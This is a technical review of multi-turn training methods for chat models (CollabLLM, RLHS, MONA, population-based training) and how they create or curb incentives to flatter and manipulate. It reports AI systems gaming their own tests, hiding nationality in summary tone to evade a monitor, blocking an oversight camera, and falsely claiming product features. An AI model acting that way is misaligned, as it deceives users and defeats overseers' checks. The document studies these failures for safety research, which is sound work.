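In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user and the model also continue the conversation after each candidate response, but for at most w more turns. The program scores the whole conversation, including the simulated part, and averages the scores over several continuations to get the "multiturn-aware reward".

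The window w sets the optimization horizon directly. At w = 0, the program scores the conversation as soon as the model has responded, so ASK gets no credit for the edit it makes possible. At w = 1, the score includes the edit. Effects beyond the window don't affect the score, whereas a discount gradually reduces their weight.

The score has three parts. The first measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The second subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for the conversation's length. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

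The length of the window can change which response scores higher. In one coding request, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words but leaves several details open. The model can either ask what the user wants or write the code immediately, in this case converting the text to lower case and removing common words without asking. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the finished code, while both responses score zero on the task measure because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With a window of two or three turns, the question scores much higher because the simulated user answers it and the model then writes the right function.

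Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document writing, coding and math, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who knows the goal. They compared it with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The table shows results for the version they trained on preferences between its own new responses.

| Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
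| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct math answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, coding | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, math | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarize these results as average relative improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baseline. Task performance rose by between 1.8 and 4 points, and the much larger gains were in interactivity, which the reward measures directly. The model also wrote less in all three tasks, so it did not become more interactive by writing more.

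On the document task, Wu and colleagues varied only the window. Looking ahead generally gave better documents in fewer words than scoring the immediate response, even when the immediate score had the same three parts. They recommend a window of two turns to balance quality against computation.

The habit of asking questions carried over to a test the model had not trained on, which mixed ambiguous and clear questions. After training on coding conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, down from 90% to 72%. It had partly learned to ask more often, whether or not asking was useful.

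Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of CollabLLM rose as conversations went on.

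Participants rated their own documents, so a friendlier assistant could have raised the ratings without improving the documents. Friendliness doesn't explain the time saved as easily. One user of the untrained model complained that it agreed with almost everything, and one user of CollabLLM complained that it asked for information they had already given. Suh and colleagues, who used a smaller model and a different reward, found no such benefit from an instructed simulator, so CollabLLM's success with people may not carry over to other versions of the method.

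### Showing raters the consequences

Simulating the future can also correct ratings that would reward misleading answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study chatbots that advise people on decisions, such as which television to buy. A customer who rates the chat before the purchase must guess how the television will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating.

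Liang and colleagues call this a foresight rating because it reflects the benefit the customer expects after the chat. Their alternative is a hindsight rating, for which a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the rater sees both before giving a score. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

The simulation must not take its facts from the chatbot. A language model that reads the chatbot's false claim might simulate a customer enjoying 8K pictures. Liang and colleagues therefore propose leaving the chat out of the prompt when the program simulates the outcome. The simulation may still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot's claims can't bias it in the chatbot's favor. The chat still affects what the customer buys, as advice should.

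In their simulated shop, the chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three products, which the customer has to ask about. Buying a product that fails the customer's requirement has a value of −1, and buying nothing has a value of 0. Buying a suitable product has a value equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduces the value. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the customer and the rater.

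Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the customer's actual benefit below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have and to play down their faults. When the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before giving a rating, training raised both satisfaction and benefit. The same pattern appeared with chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

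Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants had a requirement, chose questions from a menu, read prewritten chatbot replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after learning whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
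| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Training used a language model's ratings rather than these people's, but their later ratings confirm that the simulated outcomes captured something they cared about.

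Although all the training was about shopping, the honesty also carried over somewhat to a set of tests for made-up facts. The original model averaged 0.44 on these tests, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

Here a longer view made the model less manipulative, which seems to conflict with the lesson of FLATTER. The effect depends on what the later score measures. RLHS scores whether the customer got what they needed, so a false claim about 8K lowers the score. A Q-function that predicts purchases, as in the A/B tests that Jiang and colleagues propose, would score the same claim higher because it helps make the sale. The MONA paper, which presents a training method that relies on an overseer's forecasts, goes further and objects to using observed outcomes as rewards at all.

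### When the simulated user resists flattery

In the cover-letter example, FLATTER scores 1.5 only if the simulated user is charmed. If the simulated user judges the second reply on its merits, FLATTER scores 0.8, below ASK's 1.3. The real users, the model and the training code are the same in both cases.

Simulated users may also differ from one another. If a proportion p of them are charmed, FLATTER's average score is 0.8 + 0.7p, which exceeds ANSWER's score when p is above 2/7 (about 29%) and ASK's when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). A developer could therefore change FLATTER's rank by changing the mix of simulated personalities, perhaps without noticing the effect.

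If real users reward flattery, a Q-function trained on logs of their conversations will predict higher returns for flattering turns the more accurate it becomes. A simulated user can be designed to reward flattery less than real users do, but making it more realistic, which usually improves training, may restore the incentive to flatter.

One way around this conflict is to let the simulated user react as a person would and have a separate grader do the scoring. The user can then reply warmly to the compliment, while the grader compares the finished letter with the job description and gives it 0.2. CollabLLM partly works this way. Its document task compares the final text with a target article, so compliments can't affect that score. But a language model rates interactivity by reading the conversation, and a pleasant exchange could raise that rating.

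## Scoring turns by an overseer's forecast and ignoring outcomes

Q-functions and simulated conversations both value a response by what follows it. An overseer, the person or system that supplies the training score, can instead predict how useful a response will be, without ever checking what happened. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to keep a model from learning harmful multi-step strategies, even ones the overseer wouldn't recognize as harmful.

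Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. Single-step reward hacking needs only one undesired action, while multi-step reward hacking earns its return only because at least two steps of an undesired strategy work together. In a conversation, a step is normally a turn. FLATTER is a multi-step hack when γ is 1, because the compliment earns the higher return only because of the second rating it leads to.

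### Immediate reward plus approval

MONA gives each response two rewards and trains the model to maximize their sum, one turn at a time:

π(h) = argmax over a of [ r_I(h, a) + r_A(h, a) ]

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the response improves the prospects for later turns. The formula contains no reward from a later turn, so γ is 0.

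In the cover-letter example, suppose the overseer expects the clarifying question to lead to a much better edit and gives ASK an approval of +0.5. The overseer doesn't expect general advice or praise to improve the later help, so ANSWER and FLATTER get nothing extra. ASK then scores 0.9, ANSWER 0.7 and FLATTER 0.6, so myopic training selects the clarifying question regardless of the charmed user's second rating.

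The scores depend on what the overseer forecasts. An overseer who tried to predict the user's next rating, and knew that people like praise, would add 0.9 to both FLATTER and ASK, and 0.3 to ANSWER. FLATTER would again have the highest score, 1.5, even though no one had observed a second turn.

A single score can cover both rewards. The overseer can be a person, a reward model trained on people's forecasts, or a language model that follows written principles. Training happens offline, so a forecast can take far longer than the conversation did, and Farquhar and colleagues even suggest commissioning research projects. But the overseer must not use the actual result of the response. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step-by-step rewards that a program calculates backwards from outcomes. That excludes the Q-function in IterPO and the learned turn shares in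 Norm-ITPO, although both assign a score to each turn.

The training code barely changes. The program generates whole episodes, splits them into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. This is close to per-response training with annotators who think ahead, but under MONA annotators are explicitly required to think ahead and may not look at what happened after the response.

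Annotators often think ahead without being told to. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research showing this, and they cite Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) for using human feedback myopically. If a score already includes a forecast, passing later scores back to earlier turns counts the future twice. ASK's 0.9 includes credit for the edit it makes possible, so a program that also added the edit's 0.9 would give ASK 1.8.

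Counting the future twice can also change what the model learns. If the overseer gives 0.9 to every reasonable question, training on the sum of the scores gives the model 4.5 for asking five in a row, which rewards it for delaying the edit. Training on each score separately teaches the model to ask another question only when that question scores higher than any other reply available at that point.

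### Which later turns the model has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a result about incentives. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from an action to the states it affects and from those states to the rewards. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. The agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

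In ordinary reinforcement learning, the opening response can affect its own training score through every later state and reward. MONA limits this influence to the state that the response immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The compliment still improves the user's mood, but that mood doesn't affect the score used to train the compliment.

A model trained this way has an incentive to control the approval itself by making the overseer overestimate a response's usefulness. For example, it could add a persuasive but false explanation of why it asked a question. The proof also relies on a diagram in which no later state affects the approval. If the overseer looks at the second turn before scoring the first, the diagram needs an arrow from that turn to the approval, and the result no longer holds.

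A developer can also let the model optimize over a few turns. If M is the number of turns, so that M = 1 is MONA itself, the score for turn t becomes

r_I(t) + γ r_I(t+1) + … + γᴹ⁻¹ r_I(t+M−1) + r_A(t+M−1)

The approval covers everything after the last of these turns. Like CollabLLM's window, the formula can count rewards up to the cutoff in full and leaves out all later ones. In the two-turn cover-letter chat, M = 2 covers the whole conversation, so the user's second rating is back in the total and FLATTER scores highest again.

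Turns beyond the cutoff can still affect a score indirectly. With M = 2, the score for turn 1 includes the reward at turn 2, and the model chooses its response at turn 2 partly for its effect on turn 3. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than optimizing the whole conversation, though they say its effects are hard to predict.

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In a small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the path with the highest total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses a different path and gets −91. For the same reason, a model with a short horizon can find a long reward hack by accident if the first stage earns reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that a horizon of M steps rules out hacks longer than M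 steps, though they consider finding one by accident much less dangerous than searching for one deliberately.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to make multi-step hacks easy to see. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and had two steps each.

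In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem, then writes code to pass them. A language model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so its prompt included an instruction to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

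Ordinary reinforcement learning produced high rewards and bad code. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to functions that always returned the same value. Training with MONA produced lower rewards but much better results on a separate set of good tests, and for the sorting problem, its model wrote a function that sorted the list.

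Credit assignment explains the difference. Ten copies of an easy test are all valid and correct, so they score as well at the first step as ten varied tests. Easy tests increase the reward only at the second step, where they make the code trivial to write. MONA never counts that later reward toward the model's choice of tests.

In the second environment, the model must review a loan application without using the applicant's nationality. The model writes a summary, a monitor penalizes any hint of nationality in it, and the model then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A right decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

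Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that the same figures left very little disposable income.

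To confirm that nationality was driving the decisions, the team switched the applicants' nationalities and kept the correct answers the same. The ordinary model's reward dropped sharply. The MONA model's reward stayed close to 0.4.

The monitor did not cause the hidden code. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and encoded it in the tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so it tried other ways of passing the information on.

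The team also tested whether the two steps depended on each other by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and letting it make the decision. Early in training, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the trained model, which suggests that the summaries worked by exploiting ordinary reactions to a positive or negative tone. Later, the trained model outperformed the copy because it had learned to read its own summaries better than another model could. Chatbot flattery is more like the early strategy, since the user hasn't trained with the chatbot either.

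The third environment is a 4-by-4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns +1, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole and earn +2. Episodes last up to 50 steps, which allowed the team to vary the horizon. They used the value function of a well-behaved policy as the approval and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

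With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Longer horizons led it to hack the task more often by blocking the camera. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

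One experiment in the grid tested whether MONA avoids hacks only because its agents never happen to try them. Training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to train the task from scratch.

The experiments provide good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack when nothing else changes. However, the researchers designed the environments for that purpose, and they report that a fourth environment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't settle on the expected hack either. None of the environments is a chat with a user, so no person's mood or beliefs change between turns. In the programming and loan tasks, the model instead sets things up for its own next step.

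*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied the method further in the same gridworld. Using the original team's released results, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. Heath then ran new training in which two simple classifiers replaced the ideal approval, to more closely resemble a real overseer. The classifiers predict from examples whether a move belongs to intended behavior or to a hack.

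The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. Heath points out that an agent has little opportunity to hack if it fails at nearly everything. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. It is unclear whether longer training would have made the agents competent, led them to hack, or both.

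*Do models say what they learn?* also uses loan decisions, but to test whether models state the criteria they learn from reinforcement learning. The case for using MONA in dialogue therefore rests on the incentive argument and on experiments with other tasks.

### When the overseer plays out the future

Forecasting is hard, and a simulation could replace the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic because each step was trained only on its own score.

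The hack came back when the trained model learned to write positive summaries for one nationality and negative summaries for the other. The frozen decision-maker responded to the tone without recognizing what it meant, and when the team switched the applicants' nationalities, the decisions again changed with them. Freezing the decision-maker had removed the trained model's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the trained model could still learn what influenced the frozen one.

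A simulated user can play the same role as the frozen decision-maker. A program that bases approval on the simulated user's ratings rewards whatever influences that user.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table gives their six examples.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|
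| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the response would help | Only steps the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the response will be if the model continues, without seeing what it does | Steps whose value the overseer can understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report as hacks |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
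| Lets the model finish in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the model finish for real and calculates the return | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The first is safer but limits the model to plans the overseer could carry out. Recognizing a good plan is usually easier than thinking of one and executing it.

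The third option shows that a forecast can still be unsafe. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders bet that way.

Most dialogue methods that look ahead are near the bottom of the table. CollabLLM's simulated continuations are an example of the fifth option, and IterPO's Q-function, fitted to recorded outcomes, is close to the sixth. RLHS, which shows raters a simulated outcome, directly rivals the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues, who would keep the forecast and find other ways to deal with false claims made in a single reply.

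Showing the overseer even the next user message can be a problem. In the discussion under the blog post, a team member recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many careless mistakes. In a chat, though, the immediate result is the user's reply, and a delighted reply to a compliment could lead the overseer to rate the compliment more highly.

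### Who should predict the consequences?

Years before MONA, Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) objected to this kind of training, called myopic training, mainly over its safety and the effort it takes. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended it against those objections. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit discussions such as Ngo's with the concern that a model might plan ahead even if training never rewards it for doing so.

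Ngo argued that judging actions by their predicted effects makes the overseer's work much harder. To train the Go program AlphaGo in the usual way, people only had to specify who had won. To approve its moves one at a time, they would have had to understand the value of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

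Shah accepted that forecasting is a handicap if people can specify the right reward. But when consequences take decades to appear, someone has to predict them. Shah preferred that a person do this, possibly with help from other AI systems, because a person has a better idea of what counts as a good result than an agent we can't yet trust.

Ngo also questioned whether approval differs from reward in any deep sense. For any approval function M, there is a reward function for which M is the optimal Q-function:

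R(h, a) = M(h, a) − γ × (the highest M available at the next turn)

In the cover-letter example, suppose the openings have total scores of 0.9 for ASK, 0.7 for ANSWER and 0.6 for FLATTER, and the best second replies after them score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 1, the formula gives the openings rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the second-turn scores gives returns of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the same as the original scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards would therefore favor the same opening as myopic training on the approval.

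Shah replied that nobody would want to make this conversion, because the overseer has already worked out how much credit each action deserves. The formula discards that work, and the learning algorithm has to redo it. Safety depends on which kind of score people can give without dangerous mistakes. Shah's example was a well-known boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The error was in the reward, and a person approving individual moves would not have approved of circling.

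Ngo answered that a person who watched the race could also have lowered the reward. Shah agreed to some extent but maintained that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. The MONA experiments don't settle this point, but they show that the equivalence has limited practical relevance, because it requires a different reward for each training method. When Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning learned the hacks and MONA didn't.

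The objection most relevant to dialogue is that predicting manipulative text can itself manipulate the overseer. Ngo imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which persuades the overseer to approve the paragraph.

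A vaguer forecast would protect the overseer, but Ngo doubted that it could train a capable model. An overseer of a rocket's construction has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo thought a forecast good enough for that could probably reproduce the manipulation too.

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people can judge actions without adding up consequences, as when someone follows a habit or a moral rule, and that the overseer would usually be more capable than the model. Ngo expected that, on hard tasks, the overseer would judge actions by predicting their outcomes and rating those, in which case it would be simpler to look at the actual outcomes.

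Shah's position seems stronger for ordinary chats. A reviewer can see that a clarifying question is reasonable without imagining the whole conversation, and can disapprove of empty praise without predicting the user's reaction. Ngo's objection becomes more serious when a good response depends on a long plan that the reviewer can't follow. The MONA experiments don't test that case, because their overseers checked simple things, such as whether a test was correct or a summary mentioned nationality.

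Shah at first suggested making forecasting less demanding by letting the conversation finish before giving each action its own approval. Ngo called this semi-myopia and pointed out that it brings manipulation back. If several actions together lead the overseer to think the final state is wonderful, an overseer who has seen that state will approve of all of them, passing credit back to earlier actions even though the program doesn't.

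Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before judging. The MONA paper later made this a rule of its method, and its frozen-model experiment showed what can happen without the rule.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the later evidence is hard to manipulate, such as when the overseer checks the finished cover letter against the job description. MONA excludes this evidence to avoid having to decide which outcomes the model could have influenced.

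### What MONA gives up and leaves unsolved

A model trained with MONA will generally earn less reward than one trained on the full return, because it isn't trained to maximize that return. Whether this makes it worse in practice depends on how accurate the reward is. In the programming task, the model that earned less reward wrote better code. In Go, where the reward is exact, earning less would mean playing worse. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer approving one move at a time would probably have discouraged it.

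Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better than imitation in principle. If the approval is exactly the value that an expert would achieve from the next state onward, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which also justifies IterPO. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the model becomes optimal too. Real overseers can't supply such exact values, so the proofs don't predict how well the method will work.

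In 2025, the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They intended it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, though the penalty for long code outweighed the gain. Similarly, a chat reply that tells users what they want to hear can earn a high rating within one turn. If the user had rated the flattering opening 0.95 instead of 0.6, FLATTER would have beaten ASK's 0.9 despite the overseer's forecast.

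Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks easier to detect and less dangerous than multi-step ones, since a single action can undermine the evaluation in fewer ways. They recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In dialogue, a long reply can contain several stages of persuasion, and the overseer might need to judge it in parts.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes one model trained on single replies to stored histories and another trained on its own conversations with a simulated user. The second model's reward was the average of the reward model's scores for each reply. Both models' performance on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The two models shared some exploits, including piling several questions into one reply and presenting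 questions as lists of options. An overseer who gives extra approval to clarifying questions could easily encourage the same habits, even with a horizon of one turn.

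## How later turns can still shape per-turn training

Setting γ to 0 removes later scores only from the update that follows each batch of responses. Later turns can still affect training through the developer's choice of which version of the model to keep, which data to fit the reward model to, or when to read the user's reaction.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that can change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that changes its readers' tastes. A learner may have an incentive to make such changes but never act on it because the training method hides the incentive. They find that changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the rewards stay the same.

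### A game against one's past self

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, a single agent plays each round against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward for the current round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
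| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With γ = 0 the agent should defect, so cooperation in this test means that a later reward has influenced training.

Cooperation here stands for any reply that scores lower now but higher later, whether or not it is good for the user. FLATTER is an example, since it scores 0.1 less than ANSWER at the first turn and 0.6 more at the second.

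Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, at γ = 0. Each agent's policy was a single probability of defecting, and the agents couldn't see their previous moves. They almost always learned to defect, so REINFORCE passed the test.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still used γ = 0, and the ranking counted only its reward in the latest round. Even so, large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the program copied learners frequently. By the time of the ranking, a steady defector gets −1/2 and a steady cooperator gets 0, so the program copies the cooperator. No update credited a move with a later reward, but the copying step favored learners whose earlier moves had left them in a good position.

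This happened even when the program ranked the learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five cooperating learners, one of which starts to defect. The defector earns 1/2 at first, so the program copies it. In the next round, the defector faces its own earlier defection and gets −1/2, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. If no other learner changes its behavior, defection dies out within a few rounds.

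The effect isn't specific to population-based training. Cooperation also appeared when a second REINFORCE learner adjusted the policy to maximize total reward over several rounds, but not when that learner counted the reward from only one round.

### Choosing a version by its conversations

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that tests best. If they test checkpoints on whole conversations, this selection may have the same effect as the copying step in the game.

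Suppose a myopic training run produces two checkpoints. The first opens the cover-letter chat with ANSWER 90% of the time and FLATTER 10% of the time, while the second does so 70% and 30% of the time. The first scores higher on the opening alone (0.69 against 0.67), but the second scores higher on the whole conversation (1.15 against 1.05). A developer who keeps the second for its higher total has selected flattery for its effect on the next turn. Using the average score per turn would lead to the same choice, since the average here is half the total. To avoid this selection, the developer would have to compare the checkpoints on the same histories.

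Choosing a learning rate or the weights in a reward model by conversation-level results works the same way. Such choices usually influence the model much less than training does, because choosing one of 16 checkpoints supplies at most four bits of information and can only favor behavior that already differs among them. The effect could still add up over many releases.

Krueger and colleagues also measured the effect of selection in a simulated news service, where the recommender learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic and affected how often such users came back. Adding population-based training, with accuracy as the measure of success, made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training changed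 their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change people, it shows what selection can exploit but not how large the effect is in practice.

Meta has used a similar outer loop for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The reward models score one reply at a time, but the team aims to increase engagement, which depends on what users do over days. In each cycle, the team collects new conversations, refits the reward models, trains a new chat model, and picks a checkpoint to deploy. It then compares the new version with a baseline in a seven-day test on real users. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

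Nie and colleagues compare the process to climbing a hill of unknown shape. They take each step with per-response training, then use engagement tests to check whether it went uphill. The results establish that this process can raise engagement, but not how much of the effect came from choosing versions and how much from the reward models. They also don't show whether people stayed longer because the characters were better company or because the characters had learned to keep them there.

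OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how a choice between model versions can go wrong. In April 2025 the company released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had trained the model on scores for individual responses, partly using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because users in a small test, which measured usage patterns as well as ratings, seemed to like it.

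This case shows that a company can prefer a more flattering model because of users' reactions, even when training scores one response at a time. It doesn't show that selection created the flattery, since the thumbs reward probably contributed to it.

### Averages that mix old and new behavior

Later effects can also enter training without choosing between versions. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. At γ = 0, that value is the move's average immediate reward. The agent mostly cooperated in ten of the 30 runs. In three of the five runs shown in detail, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

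The agent started with one made-up memory of defecting and getting −1/2, and its previous move counted as cooperation in the first round. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation was established, however, it could last at least 50,000 rounds.

It lasted because the agent averaged over its whole past, including rounds it had played under different policies. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a phase where it defects 90% of the time and half in one where it cooperates 90% of the time. If we ignore the moment of the switch, the reward table gives these averages.

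| Rounds included | Average after defecting | Average after cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defecting phase | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Mostly cooperating phase | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Both phases together | −0.32 | −0.18 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in each phase but looks worse when the agent combines the phases, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Nine tenths of the defections come from the phase in which the previous move was usually a defection, and nine tenths of the cooperative moves come from the phase in which it was usually cooperative. Cooperating therefore gets credit for the good conditions that earlier cooperation created.

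Fresh samples from the current policy remove the bias. That policy picks its move without knowing the previous one, so its defections and cooperative moves face the same mix of conditions. The comparison then uses only one phase, and defecting comes out ahead by 0.5. REINFORCE passed because it discards old rounds after each update. Showing the agent its previous move would also help, because it could then keep a separate average for each cell of the reward table.

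A reward model fitted to logs from several versions of a chatbot could have the same bias. Suppose the older version mostly writes plain replies, and its users are in a neutral mood. The newer version is effusive from the start, so its users are already charmed when the second turn begins. Neutral users rate a plain second reply 0.6 and an effusive one 0.5, while charmed users rate them 0.9 and 0.8. If each version uses its usual style in 90% of its second replies, and the logs contain equal numbers of these replies from each version, plain replies average 0.63 and effusive ones 0.77. A reward model given only the reply would therefore learn to score effusive replies higher, even though both groups prefer plain ones. Myopic training on its scores would then reinforce effusiveness because of the mood that effusiveness had created at earlier turns.

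A reward model that reads the whole history can account for the earlier compliments. The danger remains if the history is incomplete, or if the versions served different kinds of users and the text doesn't show the difference. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), for example, use incomplete histories in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They train on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and keep only the last five messages of each history. Their method doesn't average ratings as described above, and they didn't test for this bias.

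A hidden mood isn't enough to cause this bias. Comparing two replies to the same history avoids it, and so does using only replies from the current model, as long as the reward model sees the same history. Ratings of single replies, such as hearts and thumbs, lack the protection of a comparison. Krueger and colleagues measured the bias in their game, but its effect on dialogue training has been argued for but not yet measured.

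### Moving learners between conversations

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping. The program runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward now, and the later benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. If there are more learners than rounds between rankings, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the program selects which learners to keep.

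In the game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents trained without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs still cooperated most of the time. Swapping also worked in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made the next target easier to predict.

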